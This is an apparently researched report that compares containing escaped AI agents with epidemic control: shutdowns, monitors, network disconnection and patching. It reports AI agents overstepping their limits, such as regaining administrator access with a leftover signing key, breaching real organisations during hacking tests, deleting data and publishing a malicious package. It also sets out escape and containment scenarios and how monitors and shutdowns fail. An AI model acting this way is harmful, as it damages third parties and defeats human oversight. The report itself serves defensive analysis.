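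On 19 July, agents running on a different internal OpenAI model regained administrator access using a signing key and code for forging access tokens, which the earlier agents had left in the package store. Stopping the original model would not have prevented this, since any capable agent that found the key and code could use them. This supports OpenAI's decision to rebuild the affected computer cluster from scratch instead of relying on staff to find every altered file.

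### When the runs have already ended

A shutdown also does little good if nobody notices an escape until the AI has finished, as happened in four incidents that Anthropic disclosed between July and September 2026. All four occurred during hacking tests that an outside partner had built and mistakenly left connected to the internet.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company began reviewing its records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure. It stopped all its hacking tests that day and had identified three incidents by the next day. It notified the affected organisations on 27 July. The two it managed to reach had not noticed anything. Any harm from the earliest incident, in April, had gone unrepaired for about three months.

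In August Anthropic found a fourth incident that it had missed in its earlier search. It dated from January and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious. The runs had each lasted about 10 to 34 hours of active work, so they were long over by the time anyone read the records, and there was nothing left to switch off. Anthropic could only warn the owners and help them repair the damage.

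That damage varied. Claude Opus 4.7 mistook a real company for the fictional target of its exercise, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. Claude Mythos 5 published the malicious software package described earlier and used credentials from one affected computer to enter a security company's database. The package index's security systems removed the package well before Anthropic knew about it.

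An internal Anthropic research model broke into another organisation's systems but stopped by itself once it concluded that they were real. Because Anthropic still had the weights, it could rerun the model from various points in the original attempt. The model continued its attack in most of the reruns, which suggests that the first outcome was partly luck. If Anthropic had deleted the weights straight away, it would have seen only the run in which the model stopped.

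### Thirty minutes to decide

After the incident, OpenAI wrote down when its staff should stop a run. AI monitors now review the agents' written reasoning and actions, and OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of concerning activity being detected. The most serious alerts page someone at any hour. If responders cannot confirm within 30 minutes that an alert is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

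The new rule requires a pause when people are unsure. In June, staff looked at an alert and let the test continue because they saw no need to stop it. Even allowing half an hour for the notification and another half hour for the decision, a pause on 19 July would have come by 13:03, an hour and forty minutes before the agents read the 956 secrets. The attack on Hugging Face was slower but still fast by human standards. Agents went from running code on one part of its system to controlling several clusters of machines in under 13 hours. OpenAI calculates that its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

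The rule would have helped in June only if the responders had judged the alert correctly. They had already traced the network scanning to agents in a hacking test and knew about the message board. Someone who thought this was normal behaviour in such a test could have declared a false alarm within minutes. OpenAI is therefore also defining which kinds of behaviour staff must escalate, who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. Restart approval matters because the agents returned in July after a restart.

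Thirty minutes may also be too long for faster systems. OpenAI is working on stopping tests automatically when nobody answers an alert, and it eventually wants fully automatic shutdowns for severe cases. Anthropic has already automated part of this. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a program that monitors for attempts to escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. The program blocks a flagged action before it takes effect, ends the task and alerts a person. Automatic shutdown is easier to justify inside a laboratory than outside it, because a mistaken stop in a test wastes little more than computing time, while one in a service that a hospital relies on could do harm.

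Both companies also paused work on a larger scale. OpenAI halted some of its most advanced training for two weeks and delayed certain larger training runs for longer. Anthropic suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks. These pauses were voluntary, and a company can withdraw a promise to pause. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that Anthropic had committed to pausing the training of powerful models if their capabilities outgrew its ability to control them, but rolled back that commitment in February 2026.

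All these procedures depend on someone controlling the computers that run the model. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a US think tank, proposed extending that control to the chips. An AI chip would work only with a valid licence, so an authority could cut off computing power even in a data centre that the developer didn't own. The think tank acknowledged that existing versions of the technology would need to be made harder to get round, and that countries would have to coordinate to put it in every cutting-edge AI chip. Even then, it would not stop a small model from running on television boxes, which don't use such chips.

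## Quarantine compared with disconnecting networks

A developer's shutdown does not reach copies that carry their own weights. To stop these copies from spreading, defenders have to disconnect the machines that hold them from the machines they could enter next. Health workers do much the same in an epidemic when they have no vaccine or cure, by keeping people who could pass on the disease away from people who could catch it. A patient in isolation may be as ill as before but infects fewer people, so R falls.

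### Isolating the sick and quarantining the exposed

According to the US Department of Health and Human Services guide *What is the difference between isolation and quarantine?*, isolation separates people who are sick with a contagious disease from people who are not. Quarantine restricts the movements of people exposed to the disease, who may have it without knowing. Most people in quarantine turn out to be healthy.

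Contact tracers find the people to quarantine by asking patients whom they have met recently, then warn those people and tell them to stay at home. They can also trace backwards to find out who infected a patient, or where. Thompson, Bansal and colleagues explain in *Infectious disease outbreak controllability* that this can be worthwhile because, in many diseases, a small proportion of infected people cause a high proportion of new infections, and tracing backwards can lead to them.

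Contact tracers have to reach infected people before they become infectious. If that happens two days after infection, a tracer who takes three days may be too late to prevent the next infections.

### Spread before symptoms

Doctors can isolate patients only after somebody notices that they are ill. Fraser, Riley and colleagues (2004) therefore argued in *Factors that make an infectious disease outbreak controllable* that officials need to know both R and how much of the spread comes from people who have no symptoms yet or never develop any.

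Call that share s, and let e be the effectiveness of isolation, from 0 (useless) to 1 (perfect). Isolation can prevent only the infections that would have happened after symptoms appeared, which are a share 1 − s of the total. It prevents a fraction e of those. The reproduction number with isolation is therefore

R × (1 − e(1 − s)).

Suppose R is 3 and isolation prevents 90% of the spread that would occur after symptoms appear. If a tenth of the spread comes before symptoms, isolation prevents 81% of all infections and R falls to 0.57, so the outbreak shrinks. If half the spread comes before symptoms, isolation prevents only 45% of infections and R falls to 1.65, so the outbreak keeps growing. Better hospitals would not solve this, because even perfect isolation after symptoms appear would leave R at 1.5.

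With perfect isolation, the formula reduces to R × s, the average number of people each infected person infects before showing symptoms. An outbreak then ends only if this number is below one. Fraser and colleagues estimated R and s for four diseases, and the last column of the table below follows from their threshold.

| Disease | Estimated R₀ | Share of spread without symptoms | Highest R₀ that perfect isolation could overcome |
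|---|---|---|---|
| SARS | 2 to 4 | under 11% | at least 9 |
| Smallpox | 4 to 10 | up to 20% | at least 5 |
| Pandemic influenza | under 21 | 30% to 50% | 2 to 3.3 |
| HIV | 1 to 5 | over 80% | 1 to 1.25 |

Some of these estimates are rough. The upper limit for influenza comes from a single outbreak at a boys' boarding school. But the differences are large enough to matter. HIV spreads less readily than smallpox, yet isolation would be far less effective against it, because people carry it for years before they fall ill.

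Contact tracing helps most in the middle of this range. In the model, isolating 90% of smallpox patients might not be enough, but adding contact tracing would control even the most transmissible strain if tracers found every contact immediately. Fraser and colleagues thought tracing would probably not be feasible for influenza, because symptoms appear after about two days and people are infectious for only three or four.

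Delay in isolating patients has the same effect as a larger s. If a patient has symptoms for two days before going to hospital, isolation can't prevent the infections from those two days either. *Public Health Interventions and SARS Spread, 2003* (Bell, 2004) cites evidence from Singapore that patients isolated sooner after falling ill infected fewer of their contacts.

### How isolation ended SARS

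Severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS) is a lung disease caused by a coronavirus. The first known patient fell ill in China on 16 November 2002. The World Health Organization (WHO)'s final table, *Summary of probable SARS cases* (2015), lists 8,096 cases and 774 deaths. On 5 July 2003, less than eight months after the first known illness, WHO announced that all known spread between people had stopped (CDC, *Severe Acute Respiratory Syndrome*, 2003).

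Health workers did this without a vaccine or a specific drug. They found and isolated patients, quarantined contacts and tightened infection control in hospitals. Several governments shortened the delay before isolation by opening fever hotlines and asking everyone in affected areas to take their temperature daily.

The disease also happened to suit these methods. Bell reports that nobody observed a patient spreading SARS before symptoms began. Patients were most infectious in their second week of illness, when many were already in hospital. This endangered staff, and 1,706 of the people infected were health workers, but it also meant that much of the spread happened inside hospitals, which could control it.

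Bell puts the average gap between the start of symptoms in one SARS patient and in the next person infected at 8 to 10 days. With R at 3, a rule of thumb from Fraser and colleagues gives a doubling time of about three days, the same as for the AI copies in the earlier worked example. SARS was still contained, so a three-day doubling time does not by itself make containment hopeless.

Quarantine probably contributed less than isolation, and it confined far more people. *Battling 21st-Century Scourges with a 14th-Century Toolbox* (Cetron and Simone, 2004) reports that Taiwan quarantined 50,319 close contacts of patients and that doctors diagnosed suspected or probable SARS in 112 of them, or about one case for every 450 people confined. *Quarantine for SARS, Taiwan* found that only 24 of the island's 480 confirmed patients had been in quarantine, so health workers had to find the other 95%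 by other means. Quarantine looked more productive in Beijing, where between 3.8% and 6.3% of contacts fell ill. People mostly cooperated. Toronto asked 30,000 people to stay at home and needed enforcement orders for only 27.

Border checks did almost nothing to stop SARS. Five governments scanned 35.7 million arriving travellers for fever and found no cases. In a survey of 72 patients who brought the disease into a country, 58% developed symptoms only after arriving. Bell concludes that border checks should not take resources from finding patients inside a country.

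Lifting controls too early was also a risk. According to *Progress in Global Surveillance and Response Capacity*, WHO declared Toronto free of SARS on 14 May, and the city relaxed its controls. But Canada's last patient did not fall ill until 12 June.

The same measures later worked against SARS that had escaped from laboratories. *Laboratory Diagnosis of Four Recent Sporadic Cases of Community-acquired SARS* counts 17 confirmed infections after the epidemic, 13 of them linked to laboratories. The worst of these escapes began in Beijing in 2004, when a graduate student caught the virus at an institute where she was not working with it. Dhawan and colleagues report that she travelled home by train while ill. She infected her mother, who died, and a nurse, who infected five more people. The authorities quarantined at least 747 people, and the chain of infection ended after three generations.

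People reversed this pathogen escape within months, even though the virus had reached a hospital and travelled on a train. The virus had also left its laboratory more than once, which isolation outside the laboratory could not prevent.

### Why isolation was not enough for COVID-19

The virus behind COVID-19 is closely related to the SARS virus, but people often spread it before they feel ill. Johansson, Quandelacy and colleagues (2021), in *SARS-CoV-2 Transmission From People Without COVID-19 Symptoms*, estimated that 59% of infections came from people without symptoms, with 35% from people who later fell ill and 24% from people who never did. These figures depend on assumptions about when infectiousness peaks, but the total was at least half under most plausible assumptions.

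If 59% of transmission comes from people without symptoms, perfect isolation of the sick can end an epidemic only if R is below 1.7. Moghadas, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2020), in *The implications of silent transmission for the control of COVID-19 outbreaks*, simulated a community of 10,000 people with an R₀ of 2.5. Even when everyone with symptoms was isolated immediately, the disease infected more than a quarter of the population. To keep infections below 1% of the population, health workers also had to isolate between 33% and 42% of the infected people without symptoms.

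Finding those people was difficult. England's contact tracers failed to reach one in eight people who tested positive, and in 18% of confirmed cases the patient gave no details of close contacts, according to *Suppression of the alpha, delta, and omicron variants of SARS-Cov-2 in Taiwan*.

Some governments responded with measures that did not depend on knowing who was infected. *Appraisal of China's Response to the Outbreak of COVID-19* describes how many Chinese provinces quarantined everyone returning from Hubei, where the epidemic began, for 14 days, whether or not they had met a patient. Lockdowns applied the same principle to whole populations. Australia and New Zealand were among the countries that set out to eliminate the virus within their borders, but it still circulates worldwide. COVID-19 therefore shows the limits of isolating only the sick. Separating people could still be useful,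 but it had to include millions who were healthy.

### Cutting off machines and networks

Defenders can isolate a computer by unplugging its network cable, blocking its traffic or switching it off. They can do the same to a data centre, a company's network or, in principle, a country. A wider disconnection isolates copies that nobody has found, but it also cuts off more healthy machines.

The effect of disconnecting a network depends on what has escaped. An AI that only acts on outside systems loses control of a machine once the owner cuts the connection, which is how Hugging Face stopped the attack in July 2026. A copy that relies on a hosted model stops running if defenders block its route to the provider, but it can resume if the connection comes back and its API key still works. A copy that carries its own weights keeps running without a connection. It can no longer spread, but it can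 still damage the machine it is on and anything that machine controls.

Defenders can quarantine computers by disconnecting every machine that recently exchanged data with an infected one, or that accepts the same stolen password, before they know whether the AI has entered it. Computers can keep exact records of their connections, which makes tracing more reliable than asking patients to remember whom they met. However, many household devices keep few records or none, and an intruder with full control of a machine can alter its records.

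Tracing backwards could be especially useful against a worm like the one Guan and colleagues built. Its weaker machines sent queries to the powerful machines that ran its models, so defenders could follow those queries to find the powerful machines and disconnect them first.

Taiwan released most people from SARS quarantine after 10 to 14 days, because anyone who had caught the disease would normally have fallen ill by then. Waiting doesn't make a disconnected machine safe, because a copied AI system can stay on it indefinitely. Someone has to inspect or wipe the machine before reconnecting it.

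Disconnection also becomes much more disruptive as the network gets larger. An office can manage without one laptop for a week, but a hospital may struggle without its network for an afternoon. Disconnecting a country would stop copies from crossing its borders but would not stop those already inside. The SARS border checks failed partly for a similar reason, since many infected travellers had no symptoms when they arrived.

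### An AI without symptoms

People with SARS had a fever and felt ill, but a television box running part of an AI model might keep working normally. If a copy doesn't slow or break anything, the owner has no reason to look for it, and it can spread for as long as it stays unnoticed. Such an AI has a very high s in the isolation formula, which makes it much more like HIV than SARS. If each copy would eventually make three others, and 80% of that copying happened before anyone noticed, isolation that was 90% effective would reduce R only from 3 to 2.46.

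The speed of isolation also matters. In the earlier worked example, each copy that lasted ten days made more than two others, so even perfect isolation on the tenth day would come too late to stop the spread.

Defenders have an advantage over doctors because they can change s. The time between infection and fever depends mostly on biology, while the time before anyone notices an intruder depends partly on who is monitoring the machine. Widespread testing had a similar effect during COVID-19 by finding infected people who felt well. Moghadas and colleagues' result is mildly encouraging because finding a third to two fifths of the silent cases was enough, at least when health workers isolated everyone with symptoms.

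People also need to recognise the symptoms they see. Some health workers in Toronto kept working with SARS, perhaps because they mistook it for tiredness. OpenAI's staff made a comparable mistake in June 2026, when they saw agents scanning the internal network and let the test continue. Fraser and colleagues note that isolation relies on a clear definition of a case. AI incidents don't yet have such a definition. In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) found no consensus on the best warning signs and no clear threshold for declaring an emergency. They also warn that containment may fail if an AI gains control of significant resources before anyone detects it.

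### Disconnecting the whole internet

If defenders couldn't tell which machines held copies, they might consider measures that affect every machine. Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, examines three of these for RAND, a US research organisation: an internet shutdown, an electromagnetic pulse from nuclear weapons, and specialised AI sent to fight the rogue one. The paper assumes an AI that threatens a catastrophe and has spread around the world or soon will. It considers only options that the United States might carry out alone, at short notice and with worldwide effect.

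The paper therefore leaves out local measures such as separating networks or cutting power to data centres. Vermeer thinks these are probably essential to any overall strategy, and they are the closest equivalent to isolating a patient. The paper's pessimism about its three options should not be assumed to apply to disconnection in general.

The first way to shut down the internet would be to attack its routing. The internet consists of roughly 200,000 separately run networks, which use the Border Gateway Protocol to announce which addresses they can reach. If the biggest backbone companies all withdrew these announcements at once, nearly the whole internet would become unreachable. The US government would need to control nearly all of those companies at the same time, and most of them are probably based abroad. The plan would also fail if the AI could build new routes through smaller networks.

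The second target would be the domain name system, which translates names such as those of websites into the numerical addresses that computers use. Twelve organisations run the 13 root servers at the top of this system. Nine have their headquarters in the United States and the others in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan, so Vermeer considers this the more manageable option. But many other servers keep copies of the records, so it would take about a day for most lookups to fail. A program that had stored the numerical addresses wouldn't need the lookups.

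The third way is to disconnect networks physically. They meet at more than 1,500 exchange points, and more than 600 submarine cables are in use or planned. Disabling the 10 to 20 most important exchange points and some groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic. Vermeer judges that no one could disconnect everything quickly enough to be useful, because satellites, private cables and direct links between companies would remain.

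Vermeer doubts the first two methods largely because a clever enough AI could get around them, so they might still work against a less capable worm.

Even a successful shutdown would only contain the AI. People would then have to remove the copies without the internet to coordinate the work, which could cancel much of the benefit. In the earlier example, 10,000 copies took 134 days to fall to one when defenders removed them at a rate of 0.30 a day. If a shutdown stopped all copying and removal continued at the same rate, the decline would take 31 days. If the loss of the internet slowed removal to 0.10 a day, it would take 92 days. Banks, emergency services and industrial control systems would have to cope with the shutdown throughout.

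### An electromagnetic pulse

The second option is to destroy the hardware. A nuclear warhead exploding high above the ground produces an electromagnetic pulse, and the fastest part of that pulse creates sudden high voltages in wires and circuits. At its peak of 50,000 volts per metre, this part would put 500 volts across a one-centimetre antenna, which could permanently damage small components connected to it. Devices on long cables are more vulnerable because the cables pick up more energy.

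A bigger bomb doesn't help much, since the pulse stops getting stronger above a certain explosive power. Exploding the bomb higher up spreads the pulse over a larger area but weakens it. At heights below 100 kilometres, one explosion could affect more than a million square kilometres, but only about 100,000 of them would receive more than three quarters of the peak strength. The Earth has about 150 million square kilometres of land. Covering a tenth of it at that strength would take

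15,000,000 / 100,000 = 150 detonations.

Covering all of it would take 1,500 explosions. They would also have to be spaced out so that the atmosphere could recover between them, and nobody knows how long that would take.

Vermeer lists four conditions for such an attack to make sense. First, the pulse would have to damage enough of the equipment the AI depends on, and no one can confirm that without setting one off. A windowless building with metal walls cuts the field to a tenth, and large data centres may be among the better-shielded targets. Second, the United States would need enough suitable warheads and missiles. Third, the attack would have to hurt the AI more than it hurt people's ability to fight it, but it could wreck the power grid, and the AI might restore itself from backups. Fourth, other nuclear powers would have to refrain from retaliating against an attack that looked exactly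 like a first strike.

Vermeer considers it extremely unlikely that all four would hold, especially if the pulse had to work worldwide. If responders knew where the AI was running, they could cut the power there instead. If they didn't know, 150 detonations would still leave nine tenths of the world's land without a strong pulse.

### Sending AI after AI

The third option is software that spreads from machine to machine as the rogue AI does. Vermeer describes two kinds. "Digital vermin" would copy themselves widely and tie up computing power with pointless calculations, leaving less for the rogue AI. A "hunter/killer" AI would look for the rogue AI on each machine and remove it. Nothing else in the three options is designed to find and erase copies while leaving the machines usable.

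Both would need the ability to break into computers. Vermeer assumes developers could give them this ability, since the rogue AI would already have shown that an AI could have it. The vermin would also have to adapt quickly enough to survive the rogue AI's attempts to delete them. Ideally they would have an off switch for use afterwards, but the rogue AI might find it and use it.

The harder problem with a hunter/killer is controlling it. It might need as much independence as its opponent to win, and restrictions that kept it under control could make it too weak. One advantage is that its operators could give it whole data centres to run on, while the rogue AI might have to rely on scattered devices. Vermeer thinks AI tools are more likely to work than the other two options, but calls them highly speculative. The paper doesn't estimate how many copies either kind of tool could remove, and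 it only sketches the technical requirements for the vermin.

Vermeer suggests that governments might combine the options, sending the AI tools first, then shutting down the internet to limit whatever survived, and keeping the pulse as a last resort. The tools would have to go first because they need working connections to reach infected machines, and a shutdown would cut those connections. Vermeer also argues that governments should agree on plans before a crisis, so that many could act locally at the same time instead of one attempting a worldwide measure alone. RAND has begun rehearsing such decisions. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of an exercise in which participants played senior US security officials and had to recommend a response to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents.

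## Vaccination compared with patching vulnerable machines

Quarantine and disconnection disrupt life and work for as long as they last. Vaccination lets people keep meeting, because a virus that reaches an immune person usually spreads no further. Similarly, patching lets a computer stay connected by repairing the software flaw an intruder could use to get in.

### How many people need the vaccine

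A vaccine can end an epidemic without reaching everybody. Suppose each patient would infect three others if nobody were immune. If two of those three are immune, each patient infects only one person and the epidemic stops growing. People without the vaccine benefit too, because fewer people around them can pass the disease on. Epidemiologists call this herd immunity.

*Global control of COVID-19* recounts a 1923 experiment in which immunising some mice reduced deaths by more than the vaccine's direct protection would explain. Topley and Wilson exposed cages of mice to a dangerous bacterium. It killed 96.7% of the mice in cages where none were immunised and about 33.3% where all were. In cages where a third were immunised, about 76% would have died if the vaccine had helped only the mice that received it, but 56.7% died.

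The share of people who need the vaccine follows from the reproduction number. Let v be the share who receive it, and let E be its effectiveness against transmission, from 0 (useless) to 1 (perfect). Vaccination then makes a share vE of the population immune, so the reproduction number falls to R(1 − vE). This is below 1 when

v > (1 − 1/R)/E.

If R is 3 and E is 0.9, the threshold is 0.667/0.9, or 74% of the population.

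| R without immunity | Coverage needed if E = 1 | Coverage needed if E = 0.9 | Coverage needed if E = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 56% | 71% |
| 3 | 67% | 74% | 95% |
| 6 | 83% | 93% | impossible |
| 19 | 95% | impossible | impossible |

"Impossible" means the formula gives more than 100%, so the disease would keep spreading even if everyone were vaccinated. Measles comes close to this limit. For a vaccine that is 95% effective, *Are the Objectives Proposed by the WHO for Routine Measles Vaccination Coverage* calculates a vaccination threshold of 87.7% when R is 6 and over 99% when R is 19.

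E has to measure how well the vaccine prevents people from passing the disease on. A vaccine that keeps people out of hospital but still lets them catch and spread the virus can save many lives without ending the epidemic. The formula also assumes that everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else, as *Determining Herd Immunity Thresholds for Hepatitis A Virus Transmission* notes. In practice, unvaccinated people often live near one another, so an outbreak can grow among them even when national coverage looks high enough.

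### Vaccinating around each case

Smallpox is the only human disease that people have eradicated. WHO first aimed to vaccinate 80% of the population. Fraser and colleagues' estimate of 4 to 10 for the R₀ of smallpox implies a herd immunity threshold between 75% and 90%, so 80% might not have been enough even with a perfect vaccine. The campaign came to rely on a more targeted method, now called ring vaccination, in which teams searched for patients, isolated them and vaccinated the people around them.

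Smallpox suited the method well because its rash made patients easy to recognise and the vaccine could still protect someone who received it a few days after exposure. The last natural case occurred in Somalia in October 1977, and WHO declared the disease eradicated in 1980.

*Efficacy and effectiveness of an rVSV-vectored vaccine in preventing Ebola virus disease* (Henao-Restrepo, Camacho and colleagues, 2017) reports a trial that used the same idea against Ebola. The trial began in Guinea in 2015 and later extended to Sierra Leone. Whenever a laboratory confirmed a new case, a team listed a ring of people consisting of the patient's contacts and the contacts of those contacts. The first group included people who had shared the patient's home, given care without protection or prepared the body for burial. The second was mainly neighbours and the households of high-risk contacts who lived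 elsewhere.

The researchers then assigned each ring at random to receive the vaccine immediately or 21 days later. They did not use a placebo. *The ring vaccination trial* explains that people in Guinea and abroad objected to leaving anyone at risk unprotected when a promising vaccine was available. The delay gave the researchers a comparison group for three weeks and still let them offer everyone eligible a dose.

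Of the 2,119 people who received the vaccine immediately, none developed Ebola ten days or more after their ring entered the trial. In the rings where vaccination was delayed, 16 of the 3,096 eligible people did. The estimated efficacy was 100% (95% confidence interval 68.9% to 100%). The trial showed that the vaccine worked well, but there were too few cases to show that it was perfect.

The researchers left out illnesses from the first ten days because some people had already caught the virus and the vaccine takes time to work. Vaccinating a ring therefore can't protect everyone in it. Its main benefit is preventing the next round of infections.

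Only about half the people in the rings assigned to immediate vaccination got a dose, because the trial excluded pregnant women and, at first, all children, and some adults refused. Henao-Restrepo and colleagues found that unvaccinated people in those rings also had some protection, but it is unclear how much. *Ring vaccination with rVSV-ZEBOV under expanded access* cites an interim estimate of 75.1% protection for whole rings, with a confidence interval from slightly below zero to 94.2%.

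The whole trial vaccinated fewer than 6,000 people. Protecting a population in advance would require vaccinating far more, since *Herd Immunity to Ebolaviruses Is Not a Realistic Target* puts the share who need immunity at 67% if R is 3 and 80% if R is 5. Vaccinating so few people works only when health workers can find patients and their contacts quickly. Ring vaccination would be less effective against a disease that spreads silently, for the same reason that isolation is.

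### Waiting for a vaccine

The Guinea trial came late in an epidemic with more than 28,000 cases. According to *Designs for Vaccine Studies*, transmission was already waning by the time researchers were ready to test vaccines in the field. Most of the reduction in transmission had to come from isolation, contact tracing and safer burials.

COVID-19 vaccines arrived much faster than any earlier vaccine. Scientists published the virus's genetic sequence on 11 January 2020, and the United Kingdom authorised the first thoroughly tested vaccine on 2 December, 326 days later. The previous record, for mumps in the 1960s, was about four years. Governments and companies have since adopted the 100 Days Mission, which aims to make tests, treatments and vaccines available within 100 days of recognising a new threat.

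If an epidemic's cases doubled every 30 days, they would multiply by about 10 in 100 days and by almost 1,900 in 326 days. Isolation and tracing can slow that growth, so they are worth doing even when they can't push R below 1.

In January 2026 the International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat (IPPS), which tracks progress towards the 100-day goal, found it "not yet achievable in many areas", according to the French research agency ANRS's *Launch of the 5th IPPS Implementation Report of the 100 Days Mission*. Most candidate products had got no further than Phase 1, the first small safety trials in people, according to IPPS's *100 Days Mission 5th Implementation Report Visual Summary* (2026). Cuts to research budgets and the closure of major US programmes had also disrupted the work.

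An outbreak tested these preparations four months later. On 15 May 2026 the Democratic Republic of the Congo declared an outbreak of Bundibugyo virus, a relative of the Ebola virus that caused the West African epidemic. No approved vaccine existed. Oxford researchers had a head start because they could reuse the design of the Oxford/AstraZeneca COVID-19 vaccine, and launched a first human trial 57 days after WHO declared an international emergency, according to the University of Oxford (2026). Gavi's *The world’s first Bundibugyo Ebola vaccine has entered human trials* reports that the Serum Institute of India had already made about 620,000 doses. The outbreak had more than 2,500 confirmed cases when the first volunteer received a dose in late July, according to The Eastleigh Voice's *Scientists begin first human testing of Bundibugyo Ebola vaccine*.

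The vaccine was therefore quick to design and make, but slower to test. Researchers gave the first doses in an efficacy trial on 30 November, 199 days after the outbreak was declared. By then DR Congo had recorded 12,366 confirmed cases and 6,082 deaths, according to Xinhua's *First vaccine targeting Bundibugyo Ebola virus enters efficacy trial in DR Congo* (2026). The trial began after nearly twice the 100-day target, and nobody yet knows whether the vaccine prevents the disease.

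Doctors sometimes have a related vaccine to try in the meantime. The vaccine from the Guinea trial, now sold as Ervebo, is licensed only against the West African virus. Researchers began testing it against Bundibugyo virus on 26 October, as Epicentre's *First participant vaccinated in pivotal Phase 2/3 Bundibugyo vaccine trial in DRC* (2026) reports.

### What a patch does

Software patches don't have to wait for factories or clinical trials. Once programmers have written a patch, a company can send it to every affected machine in the world within hours. Each machine that installs it is no longer susceptible to attacks through the flaw it fixes.

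The coverage formula applies to machines with little change. If each copy of a worm would make three more on an unpatched network, and a patch blocks 90% of its attempts, owners would have to patch 74% of the susceptible machines to stop it growing. Machines that the worm cannot use don't count. If copies need powerful graphics processors, defenders can concentrate on the far smaller number of computers that have them. This doesn't work against a worm like Guan and colleagues', which also spread to weaker machines.

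Patching closes a way in for all three kinds of escaped AI, but it matters most against copies that carry their own weights, because no developer can shut those copies down. It is one of the few ways to lower their R while leaving networks running.

Like a vaccine, a patch does little for those already infected. An intruder who is inside a machine when the owner patches it may stay there, and stolen passwords keep working. *Effective Delayed Patching for Transient Malware Control on Networks* (2025) points out that after Heartbleed, a flaw in widely used encryption software, administrators had to replace their cryptographic keys and revoke old certificates as well as install the patch.

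That paper also uses an epidemic model to choose which machines to patch first when defenders can't patch them all. As in ring vaccination, defenders could trace an infected machine's contacts, as they would for quarantine, and patch those first. Where connection records are reliable, this would probably be far faster than sending a vaccination team from house to house.

### How quickly patches reach machines

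Installing a patch usually takes minutes, but getting round to it takes much longer. In a small study with ten administrators, *REFN* (2025) found that they took an average of at least 4 days and 22 hours to put a fix in place, whether they worked by hand or used patch-management software.

Large organisations do worse at patching. Verizon's 2026 *Data Breach Investigations Report* covers more than 13,000 organisations and the security holes that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) lists as known to be used by attackers. CyberScoop reports that these organisations fully fixed only 26% of the listed holes in 2025, down from 38% the year before. The median time to a full fix rose from 32 days to 43.

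*Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) gives a more detailed curve, based on over a billion repair records from Qualys, a security software company. Each record covers one security hole on one system. In 2025, 35% of these holes were still open 28 days after CISA listed them, up from 27% in 2024. About 9% stayed open long term.

These figures fall close to the threshold. Suppose a worm with an R of 3 relies on one of these holes, and 35% of the machines that once had the hole still have it after four weeks of patching. The worm's R would then be 3 × 0.35 = 1.05, so the outbreak would still grow slightly. At the 2024 rate, R would be 0.81 and the outbreak would shrink. The calculation treats every record as a separate machine and assumes that the worm can reach them all equally easily, but it shows that a modest slowdown in patching could decide whether a worm spreads.

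Abbasi reports that organisations fixed more vulnerabilities than in any earlier year, but the number of records to deal with rose from 68.7 million to 527.3 million in four years. Patching quickly also carries risks. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) warns that any update may be incompatible with existing systems, and that a careless rollout can take them offline. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. It may therefore be sensible for a hospital to test a patch for a week before installing it.

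In June 2026 CISA ordered US federal agencies to fix the riskiest security holes quickly, with a three-day deadline for the most urgent, and let them postpone others. CyberScoop reports that at one large agency, only 1% of holes fell into the most urgent group and 60% could wait for the next system upgrade. With so few urgent holes, a three-day deadline is feasible. It would help against a worm whose infections double every three days, though they could still double once before everyone had complied.

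Phones and household devices are further behind. Shehada and Qian (2026), in *Aftershock*, tracked security fixes from Linux, the free software at the core of Android, to Google's Pixel phones. The median delay was 181 days, though they could measure only eight cases. Google makes both Android and the Pixel, so a $55 television box from a little-known manufacturer is unlikely to get fixes sooner, and its maker may never issue a patch. Owners could fix some devices' weaknesses without one. The Mirai botnet, for example, took over large numbers of internet-connected devices through weak passwords and outdated settings (*A Scan-Based Analysis of Internet-Exposed IoT Devices Using Shodan Data*, 2026).

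### An AI that finds another hole

Patching differs most from vaccination in what it protects against. A vaccine trains the body to recognise a pathogen, and the protection usually holds whoever passes the pathogen on. A patch closes a single security hole and doesn't stop the same AI from coming in through a different one.

A patch can have an E close to 1 against attacks through the hole it closes, but close to 0 against an AI that can exploit several others. Suppose again that R is 3 without patches. Suppose also that owners have closed each hole on 90% of machines, and that whether a machine has one patch is unrelated to whether it has the others. The AI needs only one open hole to get in.

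| Holes the AI can use | Machines with every hole closed | R |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 0.30 |
| 2 | 81% | 0.57 |
| 3 | 73% | 0.81 |
| 4 | 66% | 1.03 |
| 10 | 35% | 1.95 |

The AI can spread through any of four vulnerabilities, so it can keep spreading even though 90% of machines have each patch. More machines are probably fully patched than if owners installed each patch independently, because an owner who installs one tends to install the rest. But the missing patches are then mostly on the same neglected machines, and an AI could keep spreading among them.

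Viruses can also get past immunity by evolving, but they cannot study a vaccine to look for a way around it. AI agents can study a published patch to find the hole it fixes, then attack machines that haven't installed it. Shehada and Qian gave publicly available AI models the published fixes for 152 Linux holes and asked them to attack Android. The agents produced 17 working attacks, which took a median of 14.3 hours and $321 each. Only 3 of the 17 holes had appeared in Android's security bulletins, so people deciding which fixes were urgent would have had little warning.

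Those attacks started from an app already installed on the phone and gave that app full control of the device. A worm would still have needed a way to get the app onto the phone. The agents' speed is more worrying, since they needed hours to exploit holes that took months to close on phones.

AI can also find holes that nobody has reported. Anthropic has used Claude Mythos Preview and other models to search open-source software, which anyone may read and reuse. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic (2026) had listed 37,966 possible holes. Outside security firms had checked 6,376 of them and confirmed 94.2% as real. An escaped AI with similar abilities would have many ways in, and there would be no patch for a hole that only it knew about. Defenders would be like doctors facing a new disease, and would have to rely on disconnection until someone worked out how the AI was getting in.

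### Defenders searching for the same holes

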